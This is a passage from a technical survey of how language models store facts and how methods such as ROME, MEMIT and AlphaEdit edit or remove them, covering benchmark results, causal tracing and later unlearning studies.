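The key $(1, 0)$ now maps to $(0, 2)$, as intended. The key $(0, 1)$, which is at right angles to it, still maps to itself. But $(0.6, 0.8)$, which also used to map to itself, now maps to $(0, 2)$ too. Its output changed only 60% as much as the output for $(1, 0)$, though in this case that was enough to give a similar input exactly the edited subject's output.

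The matrix $C$ reduces such leaks for keys that are common. Suppose the old keys are one copy each of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and nine copies of $(0.6, 0.8)$. The same edit now gives

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4.24 & 4.32 \\ 4.32 & 6.76 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.64 \\ 2 & -0.28 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited key still maps to $(0, 2)$. The common key maps to about $(0.51, 0.98)$, much closer to its old value, because its leak has dropped from 60% to 9%. In exchange, the rare key $(0, 1)$ changes more and now maps to $(0.64, -0.28)$. Over the ten keys other than the edited one, the total squared error is 2.4, compared with 16.2 for the first edit. Using $C$ therefore minimises the total error over the sampled text, but it does not protect any particular fact, least of all one about a subject that seldom appears in the sample.

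### The standard tests

To measure the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. False statements make a harder test, since the model starts out giving them low probability. Three scores have become standard:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the true one on the edited prompt.
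- The paraphrase score is the same share on reworded prompts, and measures generalisation.
- The neighbourhood score measures specificity. It uses related subjects that share the original object, such as the Louvre for an edit to the Eiffel Tower, and counts how often the true object still beats the new one.

Later papers often use "reliability" for efficacy and "locality" for specificity. They also add "portability", which measures whether the model draws the right conclusions from the new fact.

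On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100.0% for efficacy, 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on neighbours, where the unedited model scored 78.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100.0% efficacy, but its score on neighbours fell to 40.4%. Fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move scored 70.3% on neighbours but only 48.7% on paraphrases. Changing the weights of Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons had little effect. The model gave the new object a higher probability than the original in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without any edit.

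The efficacy score is lenient because it counts an edit as a success whenever the new object is more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else. This mattered little for ROME on the edited prompts, where the new object's probability was higher by 98 percentage points on average. On paraphrases, the average difference was 63 points.

The edited models sometimes did more than repeat the new word. After an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote that it was across from St Peter's Basilica. After another moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model included Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings. Other edits made the model treat the subject as a different kind of thing. When Meng and colleagues made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model once described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The researchers call this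 essence drift, and the second term of the search for $v$ only partly prevents it.

### From one fact to thousands

ROME edits one fact at a time, and repeated edits interfere with one another. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues found in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) that ROME worked well for ten facts on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, but began to degrade at 32. They introduced another method, MEMIT, which differs from ROME in two ways.

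First, MEMIT solves for all the new facts together. If $K_1$ holds their keys and $R$ the gaps between the desired values and the current ones, the change is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1},$$

where $C_0$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight of typically 15,000. ROME insists that the new key map exactly to its new value. MEMIT instead balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones, and the weight sets the balance. In the small example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, the key $(1, 0)$ would map to $(0.5, 1)$, halfway between its old value and the requested one.

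Second, MEMIT spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J), which keeps the change to each matrix small. It computes what the residual stream should contain after layer 8, then edits the layers in order, starting with layer 3. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference between the current and target values, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each edit because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

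Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced MEMIT's compromise with a restriction. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts in a matrix $K_0$ and look for directions in which those keys have almost no component. A projection matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a change that responds to these directions, so that

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0,$$

and the outputs for the preserved facts stay the same. A further term does a similar job for facts that earlier edits inserted.

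The small example shows the limits of this restriction. If $(0.6, 0.8)$ is the only key to preserve, the free direction is $(0.8, -0.6)$, at right angles to it. An exact edit that responds only to this direction still sends $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$ and does not affect $(0.6, 0.8)$, but it sends $(0, 1)$ to $(0.75, -0.5)$. If $(0, 1)$ must also be preserved, no free direction remains and no edit is possible. A real MLP has thousands of directions, but few are completely unused. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free when its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^{\top}$, a measure of how much the preserved keys use it, is below 0.01, so the equation above holds only approximately. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that the free directions are computed from a finite sample of keys, which is another reason an edit can change outputs that should be preserved.

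The scores that made these methods prominent are now mainly of historical interest, because later tests have been much stricter.

| Method and test on CounterFact | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbours | Neighbours before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (2022), GPT-2 XL, single edits | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 78.1% |
| MEMIT (2022), GPT-J, 10,000 edits together | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 83.5% |
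| AlphaEdit (2024), Llama 3 8B, 2,000 edits in batches of 100 | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% | 89.5% |

The rows come from different models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In AlphaEdit's test on Llama 3, MEMIT reached only 65.7% efficacy and 51.6% on neighbours. Fang and colleagues found that their edited model kept its scores on six general language tests after 3,000 edits, while the scores of models edited with the other methods approached zero after 2,000. Still, AlphaEdit's neighbourhood score fell by more than 21 points. Its guarantee covers only the sampled keys, but an edit is most likely to leak to subjects whose keys resemble the edited one, and those keys may not be in the sample.

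### Letting the edited model answer freely

Comparing two probabilities does not show what a model would write. Many later evaluations instead check the answer token by token, but they use a technique called teacher forcing. If the new answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the test checks the model's first token, replaces it with the correct one if it is wrong, and then checks the next. An early mistake therefore does not affect the tokens that follow. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it ignores anything the model would have written afterwards.

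Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested editing without these aids. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering collections, and edited models on questions the models had answered wrongly. The edited models then wrote full answers, and another language model graded them. Across six methods, the success rate on Llama-2-7B-chat averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% on the usual tests. Two methods that store new facts in added modules lowered the average, scoring 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME reached 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2% and fine-tuning 61.1%.

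To find the cause of the gap, the researchers changed one part of the test at a time on Llama-3-8B. For ROME, the score fell as follows:

| Test of ROME, each row adding one change | Success |
|---|---|
| Usual test, with the same prompt as in the edit | 98.5% |
| Task instructions before the question | 93.0% |
| The model continues from its own words, without teacher forcing | 85.1% |
| A language model grades the answer, with no credit for partial matches | 78.3% |
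| The model decides where to stop | 55.6% |

The largest drop comes from the last change. One edited model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another gave the correct date, April 1st, but then said that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. So a good part of the gap comes from models that produce the new answer and then continue badly. A user would still count that as a fault, but the usual tests cannot detect it.

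Newer editing methods still score lower without teacher forcing, though the drop is smaller. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Removing teacher forcing lowered AlphaEdit's success rate from 96.2% to 78.0%, and that of UltraEdit, a more recent editor, from 89.9% to 58.5%. Three of the paper's six authors had also developed UltraEdit.

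Gu and colleagues also had the models choose between the old answer and the new one in a multiple-choice question. The unedited model picked the new answer 33.7% of the time, compared with 79.4% after editing with AlphaEdit and 37.3% after editing with UltraEdit. The researchers conclude that some editors teach a model to produce certain words without changing what it has stored. This conclusion fits UltraEdit much better than AlphaEdit. The multiple-choice prompt also contains the old answer, which may make the model more likely to choose it, so choosing it does not prove that the edit left the stored fact intact.

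In a further test, they showed the models a passage supporting the old answer. AlphaEdit's figure then fell to 5.9%, below the unedited model's 14.0%. This isn't necessarily a flaw in the edit, since people often want a model to follow the text it is given. But it means an edit offers little protection against outdated information in the prompt.

### Missing consequences and unwanted ones

If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers should also place the tower in Italy and out of sight of the Louvre. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) names two benchmarks that test whether an edit spreads to related facts in this way, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, whose questions require several steps of reasoning.

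ROME's formula suggests why many consequences of an edit fail to follow. The edit takes effect in proportion to $g(x)$, so it works mainly where the model computes a key close to $k$, normally at the end of the subject's name. The question "Which famous tower stands in Rome?" doesn't name the Eiffel Tower, so there is no key close to $k$ for the edit to act on before the model answers. Meng and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that storing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse takes two edits. MEMIT has the same limitation. The edit may also fail when a question describes the subject without naming it, for example as "the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built".

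*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured portability from free-form answers to questions about aliases, reversed relations and other consequences of an edit. After a long series of AlphaEdit edits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the new answer in 69.5% of cases and in 55.5% when the question was reworded, but portability was only 8.6%.

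Low portability scores are easier to interpret against a baseline. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, portability was 4.4% before any edit. A single ROME edit raised it to 18.0%, and a single AlphaEdit edit raised it to 8.9%. Putting the new fact in the prompt instead raised it to 41.9%. So the model can draw some consequences from a weight edit, but far fewer than when the fact is in its prompt.

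Ren and colleagues also found a failure in the reasoning model that short answers would not reveal. An edit could make the correct next word likely, but the model returned to the old fact when it reasoned at length. In some cases it generated an explanation to reconcile the old and new facts. One likely reason for the return to the old fact is that a long chain of reasoning draws on a fact in several ways, and the edit covers only some of them.

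The opposite failure is spill-over, where an edit also changes facts that should stay the same. The leak $g(x)$ is largest for subjects whose keys are similar to the edited subject's, and CounterFact's neighbourhood score tests these subjects. Tests that use random unrelated facts miss most of this damage, so a high locality score means little unless the test includes subjects close to the edited one. On ZsRE, an older question-answering benchmark, Meng and colleagues found that specificity stayed between 23% and 25% for every method they tried, including the fine-tuning that ruined most neighbouring facts on CounterFact.

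### Collapse after many edits

Leaks become more serious when edits follow one another. In the small example, the first edit accidentally changed the output for $(0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose an engineer repairs that key with a second edit of the same kind, again with $C$ equal to the identity. The repair works, but it also changes the output for $(1, 0)$ from $(0, 2)$ to $(0.36, 1.28)$, which undoes 36% of the first edit. With thousands of edits, each one disturbs the earlier ones as well as the model's original knowledge.

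*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes two phases of forgetting. At first, scores on neighbouring facts decline steadily. Then the model abruptly loses earlier edits and general abilities together. A single ROME edit could trigger the second phase, while MEMIT was less vulnerable to such edits.

Yang and colleagues tested free answers after applying 1,000 edits one after another to three models. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT gave the right answer at most 0.2% of the time. The original ROME code computed keys inconsistently, but Yang and colleagues used a corrected version, so that error doesn't explain the collapse. Fine-tuning retained an average of 40.5% of the new answers, but it left the models answering only 0.4% to 20.4% of unrelated questions correctly. MEMIT did best when it inserted all the facts in one batch, as its developers had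 done, but its accuracy still stayed below 30% for 1,000 edits. An engineer who receives corrections week by week can't insert them all in one batch.

Ren and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. Activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest direction varies about 100 million times as much as the weakest. They compare the change that an edit causes in each direction with the usual size of activations there:

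$$R_j = \frac{\text{change along direction } j}{\text{typical size along direction } j}.$$

If an edit adds 0.05 in a direction where activations are typically about 10, the ratio $R_j$ is 0.005. The same addition in a direction where they are typically about 0.01 gives a ratio of 5, which means the edit far outweighs the original signal. If successive edits shift activations the same way, the ratio grows with every edit.

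As evidence, Ren and colleagues report that larger typical ratios went with lower reliability, with rank correlations of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant. The two strong correlations are weaker support than they appear, because both quantities tend to change steadily as edits accumulate and could correlate strongly even if distortion in the weak directions did no harm. Ren and colleagues call the explanation a falsifiable hypothesis and do not claim that the weak directions carry anything important.

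Edited facts are also hard to edit again. Gu and colleagues inserted 1,000 facts, replaced them with contradictory ones, and then inserted the first set again. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the newly inserted answer in 79.4% of multiple-choice questions after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. Subtracting an edit from the matrix would avoid this problem, but only if the engineer had kept a record of the change and no later edits depended on it.

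### The strongest current methods

The leading weight editors of 2026 mostly refine AlphaEdit's idea of restricting changes to unused directions. AlphaEdit's projection onto those directions is approximate, so changes still leak outside them, and *BetaEdit* (2026) addresses this leakage. In its tests on LLaMA3, AlphaEdit's scores drop to zero in several settings where BetaEdit still works. *LOKI* (2026) adds a procedure for selecting layers, which also substantially improved AlphaEdit at 1,000 edits.

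Generalisation remains a weak point even for short series of edits. In one of LOKI's comparisons, AlphaEdit reached 87% reliability after 75 edits, while MEMIT reached 43% and ROME 2%. AlphaEdit scored only 28% on prompts that differed more from those used in the edits, compared with 21% for the unedited model. Another new method, RoSE, targets several facts about the same subject. Its overall score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40, according to *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026).

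Rankings of editing methods also change between studies. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), MEMIT scores below 5% on long series of edits and AlphaEdit does far better, but in some of BetaEdit's tests MEMIT still works and AlphaEdit fails. Differences in batch size and tuning may explain some of this. Ren and colleagues found AlphaEdit sensitive to its settings and to the model's design, and Gu and colleagues left Mistral out of their comparison because AlphaEdit had no published settings for that model and scored zero on it.

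The strongest competitor Ren and colleagues included, SCR, does not change the weights. It stores new facts as text, retrieves the relevant ones for each question and adds them to the prompt. The table gives results for the reasoning model after a long series of edits.

| Method | New answer | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
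| ROME | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| SCR (retrieval) | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

After editing with AlphaEdit, the model's accuracy on unrelated facts was 8.0%, compared with 15.5% before, so it lost about half of its correct answers. On mathematical reasoning, AlphaEdit stayed close to the original model even after 100 edits, whereas ROME's accuracy fell almost to zero. Retrieval did better than every weight editor in the comparison and took less time to add a fact. However, it slows down each answer because the model has to search for facts and read a longer prompt, while a model with edited weights answers as fast as before.

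## Whether knowing the location tells you where to edit

ROME and MEMIT change a model's answers by editing layers that causal tracing highlighted, which looks like evidence that those layers hold the facts and that engineers can use tracing to choose where to edit. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing only on averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them one fact at a time. If an edit works by replacing what a layer has stored, it should work best at the layers where tracing locates that fact.

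They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of them, the tracing effect was strongest well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for instance in layers 16 to 20 of the model's 28. They then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact, trying nine different layers. Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

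$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51, for example, scores 0.5.

Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and rewrite score at layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, so facts with a stronger tracing effect there were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite. At most layers the correlation was close to zero. In their statistical models of the rewrite score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

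Those two percentages need careful interpretation because ROME nearly always succeeded. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. Scores on reworded prompts were harder to predict from the layer, which left more for tracing to explain. The layer alone explained 27.9% of the variance in those scores, and adding tracing raised the figure to 30.3%. Tracing therefore provides a little information about where an edit will work, but far too little to choose a layer by.

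Tracing could also fail to predict success if most facts were spread across so many layers that an edit at any layer would affect part of them. To check this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Adding tracing still raised the explained variance in edit success only from 92.7% to 92.9%. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for the ZsRE questions, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero. These tests all used short English prompts about simple facts, in models with at most 6 billion weights, and the researchers warn that larger models or other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

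### Making the edit resemble the trace

ROME inserts a false answer, whereas tracing restores a true one, so their results might differ simply because the tasks differ. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other editing problems that resemble tracing more closely. They tried each with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning that limited how much the weights could change. For each problem, the table shows the editing method with which tracing helped most.

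| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer | With tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise corrupts the subject | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less probable | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more probable | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer although noise corrupts the subject | 63.4% | 66.6% |

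Tracing helped most with fact forcing, where it added about 3 percentage points. Fact forcing copies the tracing experiment almost exactly, including the noise, and has little practical use. Tracing added almost nothing for fact erasure, which matters more to engineers, since a person who wants to delete a fact would seem to need its location most.

Tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average when it computes its edit at that token, so Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing was useless. But it did not provide a way to choose the layer for a given fact.

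### Why an edit can work where the fact is not stored

The residual stream is a running sum, so an edit can outweigh a stored fact without changing it. Suppose layer 17 adds 5 to the score of "Seattle" and nothing to the score of "Paris". If an edit to layer 6 ends up adding 8 to the score of "Paris", the model answers "Paris", even though layer 17's contribution is unchanged.

An early edit can also change what later layers receive. If the vector for "Space Needle" leaves layer 6 resembling the vector of a Parisian monument, the unedited layers above may retrieve facts about Paris. ROME can work either way, because its search for a new output at the chosen layer evaluates only the whole model's final output.

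Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

If the explanation is right, a successful edit can leave the old fact in the weights. This is a serious problem for someone who wants the old information gone, though not for someone who only wants a new answer to a particular question.

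### Optimised edits at random locations

Researchers often reason in the other direction too, from editing to location. They edit a proposed location and, if behaviour changes as expected, treat that as confirmation that the location is right. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this reasoning in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

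They began with an existing method called inference-time intervention, which trains a small classifier for each head to tell true answers from false ones using the head's activations. It keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. While the model runs, it adds to each chosen head's output a vector that points from the average activation for false answers towards the average for true ones.

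Wang and Veitch compared this edit on the chosen heads with the same edit on 16 random selections of 16 heads each, scoring the model's answers for both truthfulness and informativeness. Editing the chosen heads gave far better scores ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

The comparison with random heads was less fair than it seems, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the edit. In a head where true and false answers produce similar activations, the classifier is inaccurate and the difference between the average activations is mostly noise. A random head may therefore have received a bad edit, even if a good edit existed for that head.

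To give every head its best chance, Wang and Veitch replaced the fixed vectors with trained ones. Their training objective raised the probability of true answers relative to false ones. For a set $S$ of heads in one layer, the trained edit adds the following to the residual stream:

$$(a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h\, b_h .$$

Here $o$ lists the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and $W_h$ is the output matrix of head $h$. Training finds the vector $a$, which sets the strength of the edit for each token, and the vectors $b_h$, which set its direction. The edit is equivalent to a rank-one change to the layer's combined output matrix, so the result applies to weights as well as activations.

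The trained edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training the output matrices of every head in the model. But trained edits at random heads were often just as good. These were the same random heads as before, so the earlier gap came from the quality of the edits.

Editing sixteen heads might give enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch picked 24 single heads at random and trained a separate edit for each. Five of these edits matched the result of training the output matrices throughout the model, and none of those five heads had an accurate classifier.

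Calling these "single head" edits slightly overstates how narrow they were, because each edit writes through one head's output matrix, but $a$ in the formula can read the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Edits at the other 19 heads also fell short, so the choice of head matters, but the classifiers did not identify the heads that worked.

These results mean that we can't conclude that a model encodes a behaviour at a location just because an edit there changes the behaviour as predicted. They don't rule out the weaker claim that an engineer can change the behaviour by editing that location, or the possibility that another experiment could find a location for truthfulness. The chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which may mean that they affect how the model ranks given answers more than what it writes.

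In the version published by ICLR Blogposts, Wang and Veitch say that the strictest standard would require a location to be unique, or at least necessary. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would require that standard, because otherwise a change elsewhere could make the model untruthful without affecting those heads. Wang and Veitch accept that weaker standards may be useful, but they see no useful sense in which a behaviour is localised in a place if editing there works no better than editing a random location.

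### Choosing a layer by other signals

The choice of layer still affects the result of an edit. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) asked how much choosing a separate layer for each fact could improve the results. They tried every layer for every question in five datasets, using a corrected version of ROME on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. Then they compared the best layer for each question with the best single layer for the whole dataset.

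The single layer usually did almost as well. On CounterFact, it succeeded on 98.7% of edits in GPT-2 XL, against 100% for the best layer for each question, and on 99.95% to 100% in the other two models. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, where the single layer scored 82.6% against 89.0% in GPT-2 XL and 85.4% against 93.0% in Gemma3-12B. The position of good layers differed between models but varied little between datasets. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that the choice of layer to edit matters much more than where tracing places an individual fact.

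Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues looked for a quicker test based on gradients. For each layer $L$, they compute how the model's error on the old answer would change with the layer's weights, and do the same for the new answer. They multiply the two gradients entry by entry, add up the products, and sum over a sample of facts:

$$\text{score}(L) = \sum_i \nabla_L\, \ell(\text{old answer}_i) \cdot \nabla_L\, \ell(\text{new answer}_i).$$

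In a layer with only two weights, gradients of $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ would give a score of 3. Gradients of $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ would give zero, because the weight that affects the old answer has no effect on the new one. The method edits the layer with the highest score.

On WikiBio in GPT-2 XL, this raised the success rate to 74.8%, compared with 68.9% for the layer that tracing selected. That closes less than half of the gap to the best single layer. Across three editing methods and several datasets, the average gain in overall score over tracing was only 1.9%, and tracing did better for one combination of method and dataset. The average gain over randomly chosen layers was larger, at 8.7% across three models. Tracing also beat random choice, so averaged tracing results are somewhat useful for choosing a layer for a whole dataset.

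The gradient score measures how the model would respond to small changes in its weights, which is much closer to measuring where an edit would work than where a fact is stored. So this is not a reason to return to the idea that an editor must first find where a fact is stored. Some methods for removing knowledge select weights on a similar basis. *Navigating by Old Maps*, a 2026 paper on the pitfalls of localisation in later training, describes one called WAGLE, which chooses weights by balancing effective removal against the model's remaining usefulness.

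The best layer to edit also depends on the measure of success. Hase and colleagues checked how well edited models still predicted descriptions of the subject that they had generated before the edit, as a rough test for essence drift. Edits to later layers generally did less harm on this test, but most other scores were better for edits to earlier layers.

### The case for a fuller account of the mechanism

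Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing but object to the lesson they drew from it, that a better understanding of a model's mechanism may not always show how to change its behaviour. They argue that existing accounts of the mechanism were too narrow, concentrating on MLPs and neglecting attention and the rest of the circuit that produces an answer.

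They support this by showing that an edit can appear to succeed and still be shallow. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use that do not amount to knowledge, and that engineers will need to examine whole circuits to control models well. The claim about circuits was mostly a prediction in 2024, and they acknowledged that methods for finding circuits were new and had covered only a few tasks. The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds, since Hase and colleagues themselves thought interpretability would probably improve editing eventually.

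*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides the main experimental counterexample. Unlearning means removing knowledge or an ability from a trained model. The paper builds on earlier work that divides factual recall into two stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, MLPs first add information about the athlete, including the sport, to the residual stream. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Methods such as causal tracing rank parts by their effect on the final output, so they may favour the extraction stage. An edit there could block one way of expressing the fact while leaving the information available for other ways of expressing it.

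The researchers looked for the lookup stage in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using a dataset of 1,567 athletes. They trained classifiers to read an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and selected the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, whose answers don't fall into a few categories, they first identified the components that write the answer directly, then searched for the MLPs that most influenced the answer through those components.

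They fine-tuned only the selected weights to change the sport the model associates with each of 16 or 64 athletes. The sets of weights chosen from the lookup stage, by tracing or at random were mostly the same size. They also compared the results with training all the MLPs and training the whole model.

The differences appeared when the researchers tested the models in new ways. In multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup stage gave the new sport more often than any other models, by a margin of more than 40%. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly removed answers returned in models whose edits were guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% in models edited at the lookup stage.

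Guo and colleagues also used classifiers to look for the original sport inside the edited models. After edits guided by output-based methods, the classifiers could still identify it almost perfectly from the early layers. An edit to a late layer cannot change activations in earlier ones, which weakens this evidence. The multiple-choice and retraining tests don't have that problem, but the retraining result comes from only one task. Whichever parts the researchers had edited, the true answers came back too easily in one of the other tasks and hardly at all in the rest. When the researchers edited models to associate every athlete in a sport with golf, most choices of location performed about equally.

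The study by Guo and colleagues is compatible with the results of Hase and colleagues. It confirms that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, since edits to the parts that tracing chose often did no better than training the whole model. It also tested whether an edit survived a different kind of question or further training, while Hase and colleagues measured how well an edit changed the answer.

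Later work on unlearning supports both sides. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested the assumption that changing specific weights is an effective way to remove knowledge, and found in controlled experiments that it did not hold. By contrast, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, used vocabulary projection to find vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use while the model ran. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less susceptible to adversarial attacks.

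### Where information sits, where an edit works and where it lasts

Part of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: where a model stores some information, where an edit can change its answers, and where an edit will last and generalise. Most experiments cannot compare these locations because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores anything. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by choosing in advance where the information would be stored.

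Researchers took 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset and trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on their personal details. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the model's layers. When a training text was about someone in a group, only that group's weights could change. Ordinary text could change the whole model. They then tested several methods for removing the details of some people while keeping those of others.

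The researchers measured a method's precision as the chance that its changes ranked a weight holding the unwanted details above one that did not. Random changes would score 0.5. The table gives their main results for email addresses in the smaller model.

| Method | Precision | Removal of the addresses | Addresses returning after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Near chance | Weakest | Many |
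| MemFlex, which selects parts of the model by gradients | Near chance | Second weakest | Many |
| SimNPO, which trains the whole model | 0.515 | Almost as good as the best | Some |
| Training only the correct weights | 0.915 | Best | Fewest |

An edit can work without targeting the right weights. SimNPO suppressed the addresses nearly as well as the method that was given their location, although its changes were almost unrelated to that location. To test whether the removal lasted, Boglioni and colleagues trained the edited models to answer questions about other people, then prompted them up to 200 times for each removed address. The models edited using the correct location revealed the fewest addresses.

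They conclude that precise targeting makes removal more robust, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of location, because the two strongest methods also had different training objectives. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack equally well. Models also don't usually keep information in a random scatter of weights. AlphaEdit edits only certain matrices, so it could never have reached all of the information, although its precision was no better within the matrices it did edit.

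Even when the location is correct, an edit may damage other knowledge if the same weights serve other purposes. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) studied this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small models on the same Wikipedia text, using a method that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees, then applied three unlearning methods to each model. With two of the methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separated one for the same amount of forgetting. With the third, the loss was about 1.3 times smaller, a difference within the range of error.

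Wybitul and colleagues did not give the unlearning methods the location of the biology knowledge. The benefit came from how knowledge was organised in the models, although the special training may also have changed other properties. Boglioni and colleagues likewise suggest that developers with sensitive training data might do better by confining it to chosen weights from the start.

An engineer correcting an outdated answer may only need to try several layers on a sample of facts and keep the one that works best. Deleting someone's phone number is harder, because the number must stay deleted when users rephrase the question or train the model further. The evidence that knowing the location helps is strongest for deletion, but it comes from cases where researchers planted the information themselves or traced its location through a known stage of recall.

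## Experiments that tie grammar to particular weights

Claims about where a model stores knowledge are easier to test with grammar than with facts, because researchers can generate thousands of right and wrong answers. An editor changing a model's answer for the capital of Canada could substitute any city, and nobody can check every replacement or everything that should follow from it. Grammar tests use minimal pairs, which are sentences or phrases that differ in a single feature, such as "this student" and "*this students" (the asterisk marks the ungrammatical one). A language model passes if it gives the grammatical version a higher probability.

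A minimal pair is a precise target for an edit because there is only one alternative, and it is wrong for a known reason. The rule behind the pair also applies to every other noun, so a researcher can test whether an edit changed the rule or only the example. Much of the research uses BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 English minimal pairs, with one grammatical phenomenon per set. Like the efficacy score for factual edits, the test only compares two probabilities, so guessing scores 50%.

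### Two neurons for singular and plural

Niu and colleagues used minimal pairs to test the idea that MLP neurons store knowledge. Dai and colleagues had searched BERT for "knowledge neurons" by scoring neurons with integrated gradients, and Niu and colleagues applied the same search to determiners. In sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", BERT had to fill in "those" rather than "that" before the noun. The researchers put each of 283 determiner-noun pairings into 1,000 sentence frames and searched for the neurons responsible for it.

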